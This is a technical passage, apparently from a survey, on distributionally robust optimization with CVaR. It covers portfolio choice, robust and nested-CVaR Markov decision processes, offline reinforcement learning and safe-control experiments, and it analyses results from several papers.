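A gain of that order can still matter in a small sample. One simple repair is to mix the sample portfolio with equal weights. Suppose the sample portfolio's true CVaR exceeds the lowest achievable value by E on average, and the equal-weight portfolio's exceeds it by D. If the gap is quadratic in the weights and the sampling errors average zero, the best mix has an average excess of ED/(E + D). For ten assets with normal returns and equal means, 250 days and α = 5%, E is about 8.5% of the lowest CVaR according to large-sample theory. If D is 20%, the best mix lowers the excess from 8.5% to 6%. With 2,500 days, E is 0.85% and the mix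 removes only 4% of it. Lam's conclusion is thus a good guide at 2,500 days but not at 250. But finding the best mix requires knowing D, and a poorly chosen mix can do worse than the sample portfolio.

Lam's theorem applies only to the decision, so a robust problem can still supply a valid upper bound on the decision's true CVaR. Adding a bootstrapped margin to the sample solution's empirical CVaR can do the same.

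### Do the conditions hold for CVaR?

The kink in the CVaR formula doesn't by itself rule out Lam's argument, because averaging over losses with a continuous density makes the true CVaR smooth. El Karoui and colleagues prove that the weights minimising a combination of empirical CVaR and mean loss are approximately normal around the best weights in large samples, which is the form Lam's argument needs. They assume a finite fourth moment, so a power tail must have γ above 4. Without a variance penalty, γ above 2 should be enough.

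The approximation is much less convincing when the tail contains few observations. The empirical CVaR of a portfolio is piecewise linear in the weights, so its minimum is at a corner. If the weights of m assets need only sum to one, the problem has m free variables, namely m − 1 weights and the threshold t. At a unique minimum with continuous data, m observations then have losses exactly equal to t. With ten assets, 250 days and α = 5%, ten days tie at the threshold, while the whole tail holds only 12.5 days. The solution depends on those individual days, but the theory assumes a smooth density of losses around the threshold.

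El Karoui and colleagues compared the theory with simulations of five assets with normally distributed returns, using between 250 and 2,000 observations. The predicted spread of the portfolios' returns and risks approached the simulated spread as the number of observations grew, though the prediction was less accurate for risk than for return. The average simulated portfolio was also visibly worse than the best achievable one, a bias that the limit theory leaves out.

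Constraints can delay the large-sample regime further. Lam extends the theorem to constrained problems if, with probability approaching one, the data-driven decision has the same binding constraints as x*. This condition can fail badly with ten tail observations. In the example of decisions A and B, the best portfolio is entirely in A, but with 1,000 observations at α = 1%, the sample solution is entirely in B about 61% of the time. With 10,000 observations, and so a hundred in the tail, this happens less than 1% of the time.

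When the conditions fail, improvement is possible but not guaranteed. In those samples, a robust analyst who does not know any bounds on the losses also chooses B.

Lam's theorem also does not cover repairs for which KᵀHK is zero, which do not push the decision away from x* to first order. Such a repair can help even in a large sample. If the assets are interchangeable, pulling the portfolio towards equal weights is one example.

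Minimising variance is a more useful example. If returns are normal, or more generally elliptical (the contours of their density are ellipsoids), a portfolio's CVaR is its mean loss plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. For a given expected return, the portfolio with the lowest variance therefore has the lowest CVaR. Estimating variance uses all N observations, while estimating CVaR relies on the worst few. In large-sample theory, for normal returns and a known expected return, the average gap of the minimum-CVaR portfolio is 4.7 times that of the minimum-variance portfolio at α = 5%, and 14 times at α = 1%. This agrees with Lim and colleagues' results for a normal market with 400 months of data, where the worst minimum-CVaR portfolio was about 99 basis points above the lowest true CVaR, compared with 9 for the worst minimum-variance portfolio. The advantage depends on the shape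 of the return distribution, as their results for a power-tail market showed.

### What a small radius buys

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, justify robustness by its effect on variability rather than on the mean. They study rewards to be maximised and let the adversary reweight the sample, with a penalty of 1/ρ per unit of divergence. For small ρ, solving the robust problem is close to maximising the mean reward minus a multiple of ρ times the reward's variance.

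They show that the variance of the out-of-sample reward falls in proportion to ρ, while the bias lowers the mean only in proportion to ρ². The mean is flat at the best decision, so a small move away from it barely lowers the mean, but the variance is generally not flat there, so the same move reduces it noticeably. If δ is the radius of the ball, ρ is proportional to √δ, so the variance falls in proportion to √δ and the mean in proportion to δ. The mean also changes by a term of order ρ/N that can have either sign, which is why a robust decision sometimes has a slightly higher mean reward than the sample solution.

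Their two examples estimate out-of-sample performance by the bootstrap:

| Example | Data | Strength ρ | Change in mean reward | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression for breast cancer | 569 cases, 10 variables | 0.2 | 1.1% better | 33% lower |
| Logistic regression for breast cancer | 569 cases, 10 variables | 0.4 | About the same | Almost 40% lower |
| Portfolio utility | 50 months, 10 assets | 3 | 0.07% worse | 42% lower |

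In the portfolio example, every positive ρ lowered the mean, so choosing ρ by the mean alone would give the sample solution. Sizing the set by the usual confidence levels of 90% to 99% gave very conservative portfolios. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting the bootstrapped mean against the variance for a range of ρ and choosing a point that achieves most of the variance reduction with little loss in the mean.

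These results are compatible with Lam's because the two papers measure different kinds of variability. Lam's gap varies only with the sample, while the variance in Gotoh and colleagues' analysis also includes the randomness of the next outcome. Most of the reduction in that variance comes from choosing a decision with steadier rewards, and this part would persist with unlimited data. A small radius therefore helps an investor who values steadiness for its own sake, and is not mainly a correction for sampling error.

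The theorem assumes a smooth reward, which excludes the kink in CVaR, but the reasoning should carry over wherever the true CVaR is smooth at its minimum. The variance of the excess over the threshold would then fall at first order. The investor would accept a slightly higher CVaR in return for a shorter tail beyond the VaR.

### Limiting the estimated error directly

El Karoui and colleagues propose performance-based regularization, which targets sampling error without an adversary. It minimises the empirical CVaR at a chosen average return, subject to two limits:

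- The estimated variance of the portfolio's mean return, which is its sample variance divided by N, must be at most U₁.
- The estimated variance of its empirical CVaR, which is the sample variance of (loss − t)₊ divided by α²N, must be at most U₂.

Each limit approximately caps the probability that the corresponding estimate is wrong by more than a given amount. The limit on the CVaR estimate makes the problem non-convex as written, because each excess must equal (loss − t)₊ exactly. El Karoui and colleagues prove that a convex relaxation gives the same solution, so a standard quadratic solver can find it.

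Robust optimization with a small chi-square ball penalises the standard deviation of the same excess loss as performance-based regularization, so with matching settings the two methods should choose similar portfolios. Performance-based regularization gives no certificate, but it lets the investor separately control the error in the estimated mean return, which often matters more than the error in CVaR when the portfolio has a return target.

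The method was tested on ten simulated assets in three markets. In the normal and elliptical markets, the regularised portfolios had a better average trade-off between true return and true CVaR than the sample solution, with less variation. Minimum-variance portfolios did better still. In the third market, all ten assets crashed together with probability 5%, and the crash had an exponential tail. There the regularised portfolios were best on average, and the minimum-variance portfolios seemed no better than the sample solution.

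El Karoui and colleagues set the limits as percentages of the sample solution's estimated variances. In the normal and elliptical markets, they set U₁ at 92% and left U₂ nonbinding, and in the crash market they set both at 50%. They recommend choosing the limits by cross-validation in practice, but it is again difficult to judge CVaR from a few held-out tail losses. The simulations therefore show that good limits exist, but not how well an investor would find them.

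### Fixing a target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing avoids choosing a radius. As Gotoh and colleagues describe it, the decision-maker sets a target and finds the decision that meets it over the largest possible ambiguity set. For CVaR, the investor names an acceptable level T and maximises the radius at which the worst-case CVaR is still at most T. With an order-1 ball and unrestricted returns, this means choosing x to maximise

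ε = α · (T − empirical CVaR(x)) / ‖x‖∗

In the earlier example, two assets have empirical CVaRs of 8 and 12, their worst months coincide, and distance is the sum of absolute changes in returns. With a target of 11, everything goes into the first asset, and the target is met up to ε/α = 3. With a target of 13, the weights are equal, and the target is met up to ε/α = 6. The ordinary robust problem gives the same portfolios at those values of ε/α. Setting a target instead of a radius leaves the available decisions unchanged.

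Another version has no ball. It minimises k subject to the CVaR under any distribution exceeding T by at most k times that distribution's distance from the sample. At order 1, this minimises ‖x‖∗ among portfolios whose empirical CVaR is at most T. The two versions can give very different portfolios for the same target. With T = 11, this one gives equal weights, while the other puts everything into the first asset.

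A target is easier to explain to an investor than a radius, but setting one doesn't make a portfolio reliable. In the 50-month normal market of Lim and colleagues, a CVaR target of 400 basis points would have looked achievable in every run, although the true CVaR of every optimised portfolio was above 400.

### Tests on American stocks

Hai and Nam (2023), in *Robust Wasserstein Optimization and its Application in Mean-CVaR*, tested robust portfolios on the 100 largest companies in the S&P 500 at five starting dates. They chose each portfolio using two years of daily returns and followed it for eight years. With about 500 days and α = 5%, the tail held about 25 observations for 100 stocks. They set the radius with a version of Blanchet and colleagues' profile method, at 95% confidence.

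The table gives the daily CVaR and the annual Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) before trading costs.

| Test begins | CVaR, sample solution | CVaR, order 1 | CVaR, order 2 | Sharpe, sample solution | Sharpe, order 1 | Sharpe, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3.00% | 3.50% | 3.24% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2004 | 3.31% | 3.40% | 3.64% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
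| 2006 | 2.32% | 2.30% | 2.60% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 2008 | 2.31% | 3.79% | 3.64% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2009 | 1.60% | 1.62% | 1.93% | 1.05 | 1.34 | 1.33 |

Hai and Nam call the results impressive, and the order-1 portfolio did have a higher Sharpe ratio than the sample solution in four of the five tests. But the robust portfolios did badly on tail risk. The order-2 portfolio's CVaR was 8% to 58% higher than the sample solution's in all five tests. The order-1 portfolio's CVaR was within 3% of the sample solution's in 2004, 2006 and 2009. These results are best treated as ties, because an eight-year test has only about a hundred days in its tail. In 2002 and 2008, the order-1 portfolio's CVaR was 17% and 64% higher. Trading costs of 0.2% did not change the pattern.

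The order-1 portfolio had better Sharpe ratios because its average returns were higher; its volatility was also higher in every test. This may be because Hai and Nam required the worst-case mean return, not just the sample mean, to reach the investor's target. The robust portfolio therefore needed a higher sample return than the ordinary one, which can push it towards riskier stocks. As a result, the test is a poor measure of the CVaR penalty's effect on its own.

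The evidence has other weaknesses. The five test periods overlap heavily, and the one beginning in August 2008 starts just before a market crash, so its results reflect both scarce data and changed conditions. Some of the reported CVaRs cannot be right. A 5% CVaR can exceed the mean loss by at most 4.36 standard deviations. But for a rival method based on uncertain means and covariances, the 2008 test reports a CVaR of 6.93% with a standard deviation of 0.96%. The figures in the table above are within the limit, but this error casts some doubt on how they were calculated.

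Hai and Nam did not include equal weighting among the five methods they compared, although their robust portfolios were the most diversified. Diversification could explain part of the gain in returns, and equal weighting diversifies without any estimation. The 2014 paper *Improved Portfolio Choice using Second order Stochastic Dominance* includes equal weighting as a benchmark because DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal had found in 2009 that equal weighting performed about as well as several more complex methods.

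Equal weights are hard to beat with so many stocks, as a rough calculation shows. For 100 assets with normal returns and equal means, 500 days and α = 5%, the sample solution's true CVaR is about 47% above the lowest achievable value under the large-sample formula. The formula isn't accurate for errors this large, but the result suggests that equal weights would do better than the sample solution unless their own CVaR were roughly 50% above the minimum. They can be that poor when some stocks are much more volatile than others or when a few hedge the rest. The norm penalty offers a range of portfolios between the sample solution and equal weights, and the best of them should be at least as good as either. The investor gets that benefit only by finding a suitable radius from the same 25 tail observations.

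## Where does the ambiguity set go when a policy acts over many steps?

A robot, a power-grid controller or a trading system acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation it faces next. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a cost for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities for moving to each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A single run is an episode, and its total cost is the sum of the costs at each step. A cost k steps ahead is often multiplied by βᵏ, where β is a discount factor below 1. Reinforcement learning is used to look for a good policy when the transition probabilities are unknown.

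The policy replaces the decision x, and the total cost of an episode the loss. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) defines the CVaR of a policy as its mean total cost in the worst fraction α of runs. Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated CVaR is again subject to the optimizer's curse. An analyst who uses an ambiguity set to guard against this must also decide whether it should contain distributions of the total cost or of what happens at a single step.

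### A ball around episodes or around steps

If the analyst runs a policy for N episodes and records the total loss of each, the earlier results for a single decision apply unchanged to those N losses. An order-1 Wasserstein ball with the same radius for every policy provides a certificate but does not change which policy looks best, whereas a divergence ball can change it.

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also work with whole episodes. They train a generative model to produce entire sequences of states, actions and rewards, and steer it towards sequences with a low total reward. The steering weights each sequence by exp(−c · total reward) for some constant c, the same form of weights that an adversary in a KL ball uses when it attacks the mean. Generating an episode all at once also keeps small errors from accumulating, as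 they do when a model predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the input for the next.

Using whole episodes as samples is an inefficient use of data, however. A thousand steps make only 100 ten-step episodes, with five in the tail at α = 5%. If the step costs are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the CVaR of the total is 6.5σ above its mean. Estimating this CVaR from the 100 totals gives a standard error of about 0.78σ. Estimating the single-step distribution from all thousand observations, then deriving the distribution of the total from it, reduces the standard error to about 0.35σ.

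Episodes also depend on the policy that produced them, so the analyst needs new ones for each candidate policy. The same recorded steps can help evaluate many policies, because transition probabilities don't depend on the policy. These advantages hold only if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If shocks last several days and the state does not record them, a step-by-step model treats the days as independent and understates the tail of the total. Recorded episode totals already include the effect of such shocks.

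### Rectangular sets

Placing the ball around each step gives a robust Markov decision process, in which every state and action has its own ambiguity set of transition probabilities. The sets are rectangular if the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. The lowest worst-case expected cost from state s, written V(s), then satisfies

V(s) = min over a of max over P in the set for (s, a) of { c(s, a) + β · Σ P(s′)·V(s′) }

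where c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and the sum runs over next states s′. The adversary's best choice in s depends only on the values of the next states, so the analyst can start with a guess for V and update each state separately until the values settle. This method is called dynamic programming.

Without rectangularity, the adversary's choice in one state can limit its choices in another, so the problem can't be split into separate states. Chow, Tamar and colleagues note in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They cite an exception for sets that limit how many times the probabilities can deviate along a path. Most studies assume rectangular sets for computational reasons, according to *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*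 (2024).

The assumption makes the certificate more conservative because it allows every estimate to be wrong in the harmful direction at once. Suppose an episode passes through ten states, and the analyst has estimated each state's mean cost from separate data, with a standard error of s. Adding a 95% margin to every state raises the total by 16.4s. But independent errors partly cancel, so the total has a standard error of only √10·s and a 95% margin of 5.2s.

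### CVaR of the total and CVaR at every step

The same accumulation occurs with risk itself. Instead of applying CVaR once to the total cost, the analyst can apply it at every step:

nested CVaR = CVaR( c₁ + CVaR( c₂ + CVaR( c₃ + … ) ) )

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the step costs, and each CVaR is over the next random event, given the history so far. Researchers also call this iterated or dynamic CVaR, and they call the CVaR of the total cost static CVaR.

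For ten independent normal costs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each step has a CVaR of μ + 2.06σ at α = 5%, so the nested CVaR is 10μ + 20.6σ. The total cost has a standard deviation of √10·σ, so its CVaR is 10μ + 6.5σ. The nested risk above the mean is √10 (about 3.2) times as large, and over a hundred steps it would be 10 times as large. This happens because nested CVaR adds up a bad outcome at every step without letting good steps offset bad ones. For ten steps, the CVaR of the total would match the nested value only if α were about one in ten billion.

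Nested CVaR can, however, be less cautious than the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose a fair coin decides between a certain cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 2% and otherwise nothing. At α = 10%, the gamble has a CVaR of 2, the same as the certain cost, so the nested CVaR is also 2. But the total cost is 10 with probability 1% and 2 with probability 50%, so its CVaR, the average of the worst 10%, is 2.8. The nested value alone therefore doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the CVaR of the total cost.

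Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) explain in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that a policy minimising the CVaR of the total loss may pass through catastrophic states if the total risk remains acceptable, whereas nested CVaR discourages entering them at any point. Nested CVaR is also easier to minimise, because some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The CVaR of the total loss is the natural choice when losses add up, as money does, while nested CVaR suits problems in which a good outcome later cannot compensate for a disaster now.

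### CVaR as a budget for model errors

Chow and colleagues apply the reweighting formula for CVaR, with its cap of 1/α, to whole paths through a Markov decision process. At each step, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors that keep the probabilities out of each state summing to one. The product of the factors along any path may not exceed 1/α. They show that the highest expected cost the adversary can reach equals the CVaR of the total cost.

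The proof multiplies out the probability of a path, and the product of the factors acts as a single weight on that path. These weights average one, and each is at most 1/α, which are the conditions in the reweighting formula for CVaR.

At α = 5%, the budget is 20. The adversary can make one transition 20 times as likely, two 4.5 times as likely each, or ten 1.35 times as likely each. Nested CVaR instead allows a factor of 20 at every step, which could make a ten-step path up to 20¹⁰ times as likely. Deng and colleagues explain that minimising nested CVaR is equivalent to minimising expected cost in a robust Markov decision process with rectangular sets, where each transition probability can rise by a factor of at most 1/α.

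The equality that Chow and colleagues prove needs a small correction. They let each factor depend only on the current and next states, but in their proof they treat the weight as a free function of the whole path. Suppose a fair coin is flipped three times, each head costs 1, and α = 50%. The worst half of the paths are those with two or more heads, so the CVaR is 2.25. To put all the weight on these paths, the adversary must force a head after tail-head but leave the last flip fair after head-head, which it cannot do if it sees only the latest flip. The equality therefore holds if the factors may depend on the full history, and an adversary limited to the current and next states gives only a lower bound.

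Minimising the CVaR of total cost thus protects the expected cost against some model errors, but it does not protect the CVaR estimate. The budget 1/α reflects how much the analyst cares about the tail, and it does not shrink as data accumulate. Protecting the CVaR requires a second reweighting for sampling error. If the true transition probabilities are at most 1.1 times the estimated ones, a ten-step path is at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely as the model predicts. The model's CVaR at 1.9% is then an upper bound on the true CVaR at 5%. Over a hundred steps, the factor is about 14,000, and the analyst would need the model's CVaR at about four in a million to get the same bound.

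*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* similarly uses the reweighting formula to convert the robust CVaR problem with a fixed-size ambiguity set into an ordinary risk-sensitive problem that existing algorithms can handle.

If the analyst estimates the model by counting transitions, a divergence ball around it cannot include a transition that never occurred in the data, however large the budget, just as a divergence ball around the observed losses cannot include an unseen loss. A Wasserstein ball can, but it needs a distance between states, which is natural for positions or temperatures and much less natural for a list of unrelated conditions.

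### Why the total is hard to optimise

The policy that minimises the CVaR of the total cost may need to depend on the costs so far. If early costs are low, the total may stay out of the tail even when later costs are high, so the policy can take risks that it should avoid after high early costs. The 2023 work on planning addresses the related problem that many policies can have the same CVaR, because outcomes below the tail do not affect it. Its method chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with the lowest CVaR.

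Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives an exact approach. For a fixed threshold t, minimising the expected excess of the total cost over t is an ordinary expected-cost problem if the state includes the cost so far. The analyst solves it for a range of thresholds and picks the best. But the enlarged state space is hard to handle because the running cost is continuous and may be unbounded.

Chow and colleagues instead added the current risk level y to the state. The level starts at α, and 1/y is the adversary's remaining budget. When the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the level becomes yξ. It stays between 0 and 1, so a short grid covers it, and one computation appears to give the best policy for every α. Many later methods used this approach until *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave a counterexample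 in which the method predicts a CVaR of 100 for the return (higher is better) but selects a policy whose true CVaR is 0.

The recursion can understate the best achievable CVaR because it lets the policy respond to the adversary's reweighting of the states. For example, a fair coin leads to state 1 or state 2, and α = 50%. State 2 costs 3. In state 1, the policy can either accept a cost of 5 or take a gamble that costs 0 or 8 with equal probability. Accepting 5 gives a CVaR of 5, and the gamble gives 5.5, so the best achievable value is 5. In the recursion, if the adversary puts the whole tail on state 1, the policy responds by gambling, at an average cost of 4. The adversary therefore does best by putting 80% of the tail on state 1 and 20% on state 2, which gives 4.6. A real policy must commit to one action in state 1 and cannot respond to the reweighting, which exists only in the calculation.

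Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to the evaluation of a given policy. They prove that, in terms of costs, the recursion's value is a lower bound on the policy's true CVaR. The recursion can therefore make a policy look better than it is, so its value cannot serve as a certificate even when the transition probabilities are known exactly. They also construct a problem in which no single policy based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every starting α, and they recommend training a separate policy for each target level. The equivalence between CVaR and a budget for model errors still holds because it concerns a fixed policy.

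### One radius for any number of steps

Yang (2018) proves in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* that a guarantee for one step need not weaken as steps accumulate, which could happen if each step gave the ball another chance to miss the true distribution. In the model, the next state is a known function of the current state, the control action and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a change in demand. The analyst has N independent observations of the disturbance and puts a Wasserstein ball around their empirical distribution. The adversary may choose a different distribution from the ball at every step.

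The objective is the expected discounted cost over infinitely many steps. The dual from the one-step problem turns the adversary's choice into a problem with finitely many variables but a constraint for every possible disturbance. Dynamic programming then gives the robust policy and its certificate for each starting state.

Yang's theorem uses the radius from the one-step concentration bounds, at which the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − η. With at least the same probability, the certificate is no lower than the true expected cost, from every starting state at once. The proof takes the case in which the ball contains the true distribution:

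1. In the first step, replace the adversary's distribution with the true one and keep the certificate as the value of everything afterwards. The result cannot rise, because the adversary had already chosen the worst distribution.
2. Do the same for the second step, then the third, and so on. A lower cost later never raises the cost now, so the value still cannot rise.
3. Discounting makes the remaining certificate negligible after enough steps, which leaves only the true expected cost.

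Every step relies on the same event, that a single ball contains a single distribution, so additional steps don't increase the chance of failure. The theorem therefore requires the disturbances to be independent draws from one distribution. Like the one-step bounds, it also requires light tails, and its convergence is slow in many dimensions.

A robust Markov decision process with separate data for each state and action has a ball for each pair, and its guarantee requires all of them to contain their true distributions at once. With 1,000 independent balls, each must do so with probability of about 99.995% for all of them to do so with probability 95%. For normal errors, this makes each margin about 2.4 times as wide as it would be at 95%.

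The certificate's margin grows with the number of steps even though the radius stays the same. If the cost at each step is simply the disturbance, an order-1 adversary adds ε per step, for a total of ε/(1 − β), or 100ε when β = 0.99. The growth is appropriate in this case because a sample mean that is too low understates the cost at every step, so the errors do not cancel as they would across separately estimated states.

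Yang states the theorem for expected cost, but the argument extends to CVaR. Like expected cost, nested CVaR never falls when later costs rise, so the same replacements work. For the CVaR of total cost over a fixed number of steps, the analyst can add the running cost to the state. Then, if the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case expected excess over any threshold t is at least the true expected excess, so the certificate remains valid after minimising over t.

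In Yang's simulated investment problem, the same radius gave the same reliability over one step and over many. With ten observations, the robust policy's out-of-sample cost was 8% lower than the sample-based policy's, but that figure is for the radius that happened to perform best out of sample.

### How much data nested CVaR needs

Deng and colleagues study how many samples are enough to find a nearly optimal policy for nested CVaR. They assume a generative model, a simulator that can draw a next state from any state and action. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from counts of the sampled transitions and then applies dynamic programming, without placing an ambiguity ball around the estimates to account for sampling error. The bounds therefore show how much data an analyst needs to find a nearly optimal policy without that protection.

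The table gives the total number of draws for S states and A actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. Rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, Δ is the largest acceptable gap from the best policy, and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability.

| Risk level | Enough for any problem | Necessary in the hardest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any α | SA / ((1 − β)⁴α²Δ²) | (1 − αβ)SA / ((1 − β)⁴αΔ²) |
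| α at least β | SA / ((1 − β)³Δ²) | SA / ((1 − β)³Δ²) |
| α at most p_min | SA / p_min | SA / p_min |

The first upper bound comes from setting the estimation error equal to Δ. The total reward can reach 1/(1 − β), so n draws per state and action leave an error of about 1/((1 − β)√n) in an expected value. CVaR multiplies this error by up to 1/α, and errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, which gives a total of about 1/(α(1 − β)²√n).

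For a fixed α, the upper and lower bounds on the required data grow in the same way with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon 1/(1 − β). Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the required data by about 10,000 if the acceptable gap Δ stays the same, or by 100 if Δ grows in proportion to the total reward. Lowering α from 5% to 1%, however, multiplies the upper bound by 25 and the lower bound by only about 5.

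The lower figure is probably more accurate. The excess beyond the VaR is non-zero for at most a fraction α of outcomes, so its standard deviation is at most √α times the range. Using this bound instead of the full range would give 1/α rather than 1/α². Deng and colleagues report that the CVaR of the total also needs at least 1/α times as much data as the mean.

In the last row, α is so small that only the worst possible next state matters. The analyst then needs to observe each possible transition only once, and neither Δ nor the horizon affects the number of draws needed. If a transition has probability 1 in 2,000, the analyst needs about 6,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it.

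These figures depend heavily on the simulator. For a learner that must reach states by acting, Deng and colleagues convert an earlier lower bound by Du and co-authors. The converted bound grows as (1/α) raised to the horizon minus one, a factor of about 500 billion at α = 5% and ten steps. This is probably because nested CVaR can give great weight to a state the learner reaches only after a long run of unlikely events.

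### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Often the analyst has no simulator and cannot experiment, so the policy must be learned from records of what an earlier policy did. This is called offline reinforcement learning. An ordinary learner tends to favour actions that were tried only a few times and happened to turn out well, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. A robust learner gives each state and action a ball whose radius shrinks with its number of observations. Rarely tried actions then have a higher worst-case loss, and the policy avoids them unless they look much better. Researchers call this approach pessimism.

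Suppose the records for a certain state show 990 uses of one action, with an average cost of 5, and 10 uses of another, with an average cost of 4. The costs of both have a standard deviation of 3. A chi-square ball with radius 2.71/n, where n is the number of uses, adds 0.16 to the first average and 1.56 to the second. The worst-case costs are 5.16 and 5.56, so the robust learner chooses the more familiar action.

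As with a single decision, a valid certificate ensures that the robust policy's cost exceeds any other policy's by at most that other policy's penalty and estimation error. The guarantee is therefore strong if the records cover the states and actions that the best policy uses, even if they contain little data on the rest. If the records don't cover what the best policy uses, the robust policy can still do nearly as well as the best policy they do cover.

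The type of ball matters when an action has very few records. If an action appears once, at a cost of zero, a KL or chi-square ball of any radius contains only that outcome, and the action looks perfect. For that single record, the reversed KL ball with radius 2.71/(2n) allows up to 74% of the probability to go to unrecorded outcomes. If an action has no records at all, the ball has no centre, and the learner must assume the worst cost known to be possible.

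*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) studies the one-step version, where a policy decides whether to treat each person. For each person in the records, the method estimates the effect of treatment from a fitted model. It then adds a correction equal to the model's error divided by the probability of the treatment that person received. If only 1% of similar people were treated, the correction for a treated person is 100 times the model's error. The guarantees therefore assume overlap, meaning that every type of person had a reasonable chance of being treated and of not being treated.

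Mandal's ball reweights people because the policy is meant to work in a different population too. Its radius reflects how much the population is expected to change, not the sample size, so the results are only indirect evidence that pessimism protects a policy when data are scarce.

Coverage becomes harder over many steps if the ball surrounds whole episodes. Suppose the earlier policy chose the best action half the time at each of ten steps. One episode in 1,024 then follows the best policy throughout. Among 10,000 recorded episodes, about ten do, and about one of those is in the tail at α = 10%. A ball around each step can use about half of the records from every state on that path.

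## What have tests in safe control and reinforcement learning shown?

In safe control, CVaR usually appears in a constraint instead of the objective. The controller maximises reward, or minimises effort, subject to

worst-case CVaR of the safety cost ≤ limit

The safety cost might be collision depth, which is how far a vehicle intrudes into space it must leave clear. Designers often let this cost go negative when there is room to spare, and require its CVaR, the average over the worst share α of outcomes, to be at most zero. At most a share α of outcomes can then be above zero, so the constraint also caps the probability of a collision at α.

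Constraints are sensitive to estimation error because maximising reward pushes the policy to the estimated limit. Suppose the twenty losses of the running example are collision depths recorded at a speed of 1, depth is proportional to speed, and the limit is 10. The empirical CVaR is 10, so a speed of 1 just meets the limit. The worst-case CVaR over an order-1 ball with ε = 0.1 is 11, which lowers the permitted speed to 10/11, or 0.91. The controller runs 9% slower, but the limit holds even if the true CVaR is up to 10% above the empirical value.

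### Avoiding another moving agent

In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints*, Bahari Kordabad, Vlahakis and colleagues (2025) plan a path for an agent that must reach a small target within 20 steps without hitting a second agent. The plan must succeed with probability at least 90% and use as little control effort as possible. The planner has only samples of the random disturbances that push the controlled agent off course. For the second agent, it assumes the worst behaviour within known bounds.

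A score measures how well each path meets the requirements and is positive when the path succeeds. The constraint applies CVaR at α = 10% to the negative of this score. An alternative constraint requires the mean score to exceed a margin, chosen so that the score rarely falls below zero. This alternative assumes that the disturbances concentrate around their mean, as normally distributed ones do. Each plan was tested in 200 simulated runs.

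| Method | Failures without a Wasserstein ball | Failures with a Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus a margin | 20 | 14 |
| CVaR | 14 | 12 |

The target allows 20 failures, so all four plans met it. For CVaR, the ball lowered the failure rate from 7% to 6%, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the test gives little evidence that the ball made the plan safer. The robust plan kept further from the other agent and used more effort. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ball helps more when samples are scarce.

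They also use a simpler problem to show how the factor 1/α affects the choice of method. When the disturbance is a standard normal variable and α = 10%, the CVaR constraint requires a margin of 1.75 and the alternative requires 2.15. An order-1 ball adds 10ε to the CVaR margin and ε to the other, so CVaR is the more cautious method once ε exceeds about 0.04.

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues prove a guarantee using the theoretical radius. They treat the whole sequence of disturbances as one data point, which here has 40 dimensions, two for each of the 20 steps. The radius shrinks as N^(−1/40), where N is the number of samples, so halving it takes about a trillion times as many samples. If the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, Yang's approach would need only two dimensions here, because it puts the ball around the distribution of a single step's disturbance.

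### Predictive control from one recorded run

A predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* tests a version that fits a linear predictor to a single 200-step recording and collects 186 overlapping prediction errors, each covering the next ten outputs. These errors form the centre of an order-2 ball. To save computation, the CVaR constraint uses only 20 of them, so the tail contains two errors at α = 10% and four at α = 20%.

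The controller had to hold an output near zero, the lower limit of its permitted range of 0 to 2. The test covered values of α from 10% to 90% and radii from 0.00001 to 1, with 50 runs per combination, each using a new recording. The average violation rate never exceeded α. Two controllers without a CVaR constraint broke the limits 20.96% and 17.80% of the time. Larger radii reduced violations but raised the control cost.

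This design is close to a test of estimation error, because the disturbances come from the same distribution during recording and use. However, the recording always has 200 steps, so the results don't show how protection changes with the amount of data.

The ball also has almost no effect at small radii. The constraint adds ε/α to the empirical CVaR if the safety cost changes by at most one unit per unit of output. At ε = 0.0001 and α = 20%, this adds 0.0005, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.11. The violation rate was already within α at the smallest radius, so the CVaR constraint probably accounts for most of the improvement over the other two controllers. At ε = 1, the margin is at least 1.1 for every α tested, and no output can be that far from both 0 and 2. The controller could still operate because it penalises violations instead of forbidding them.

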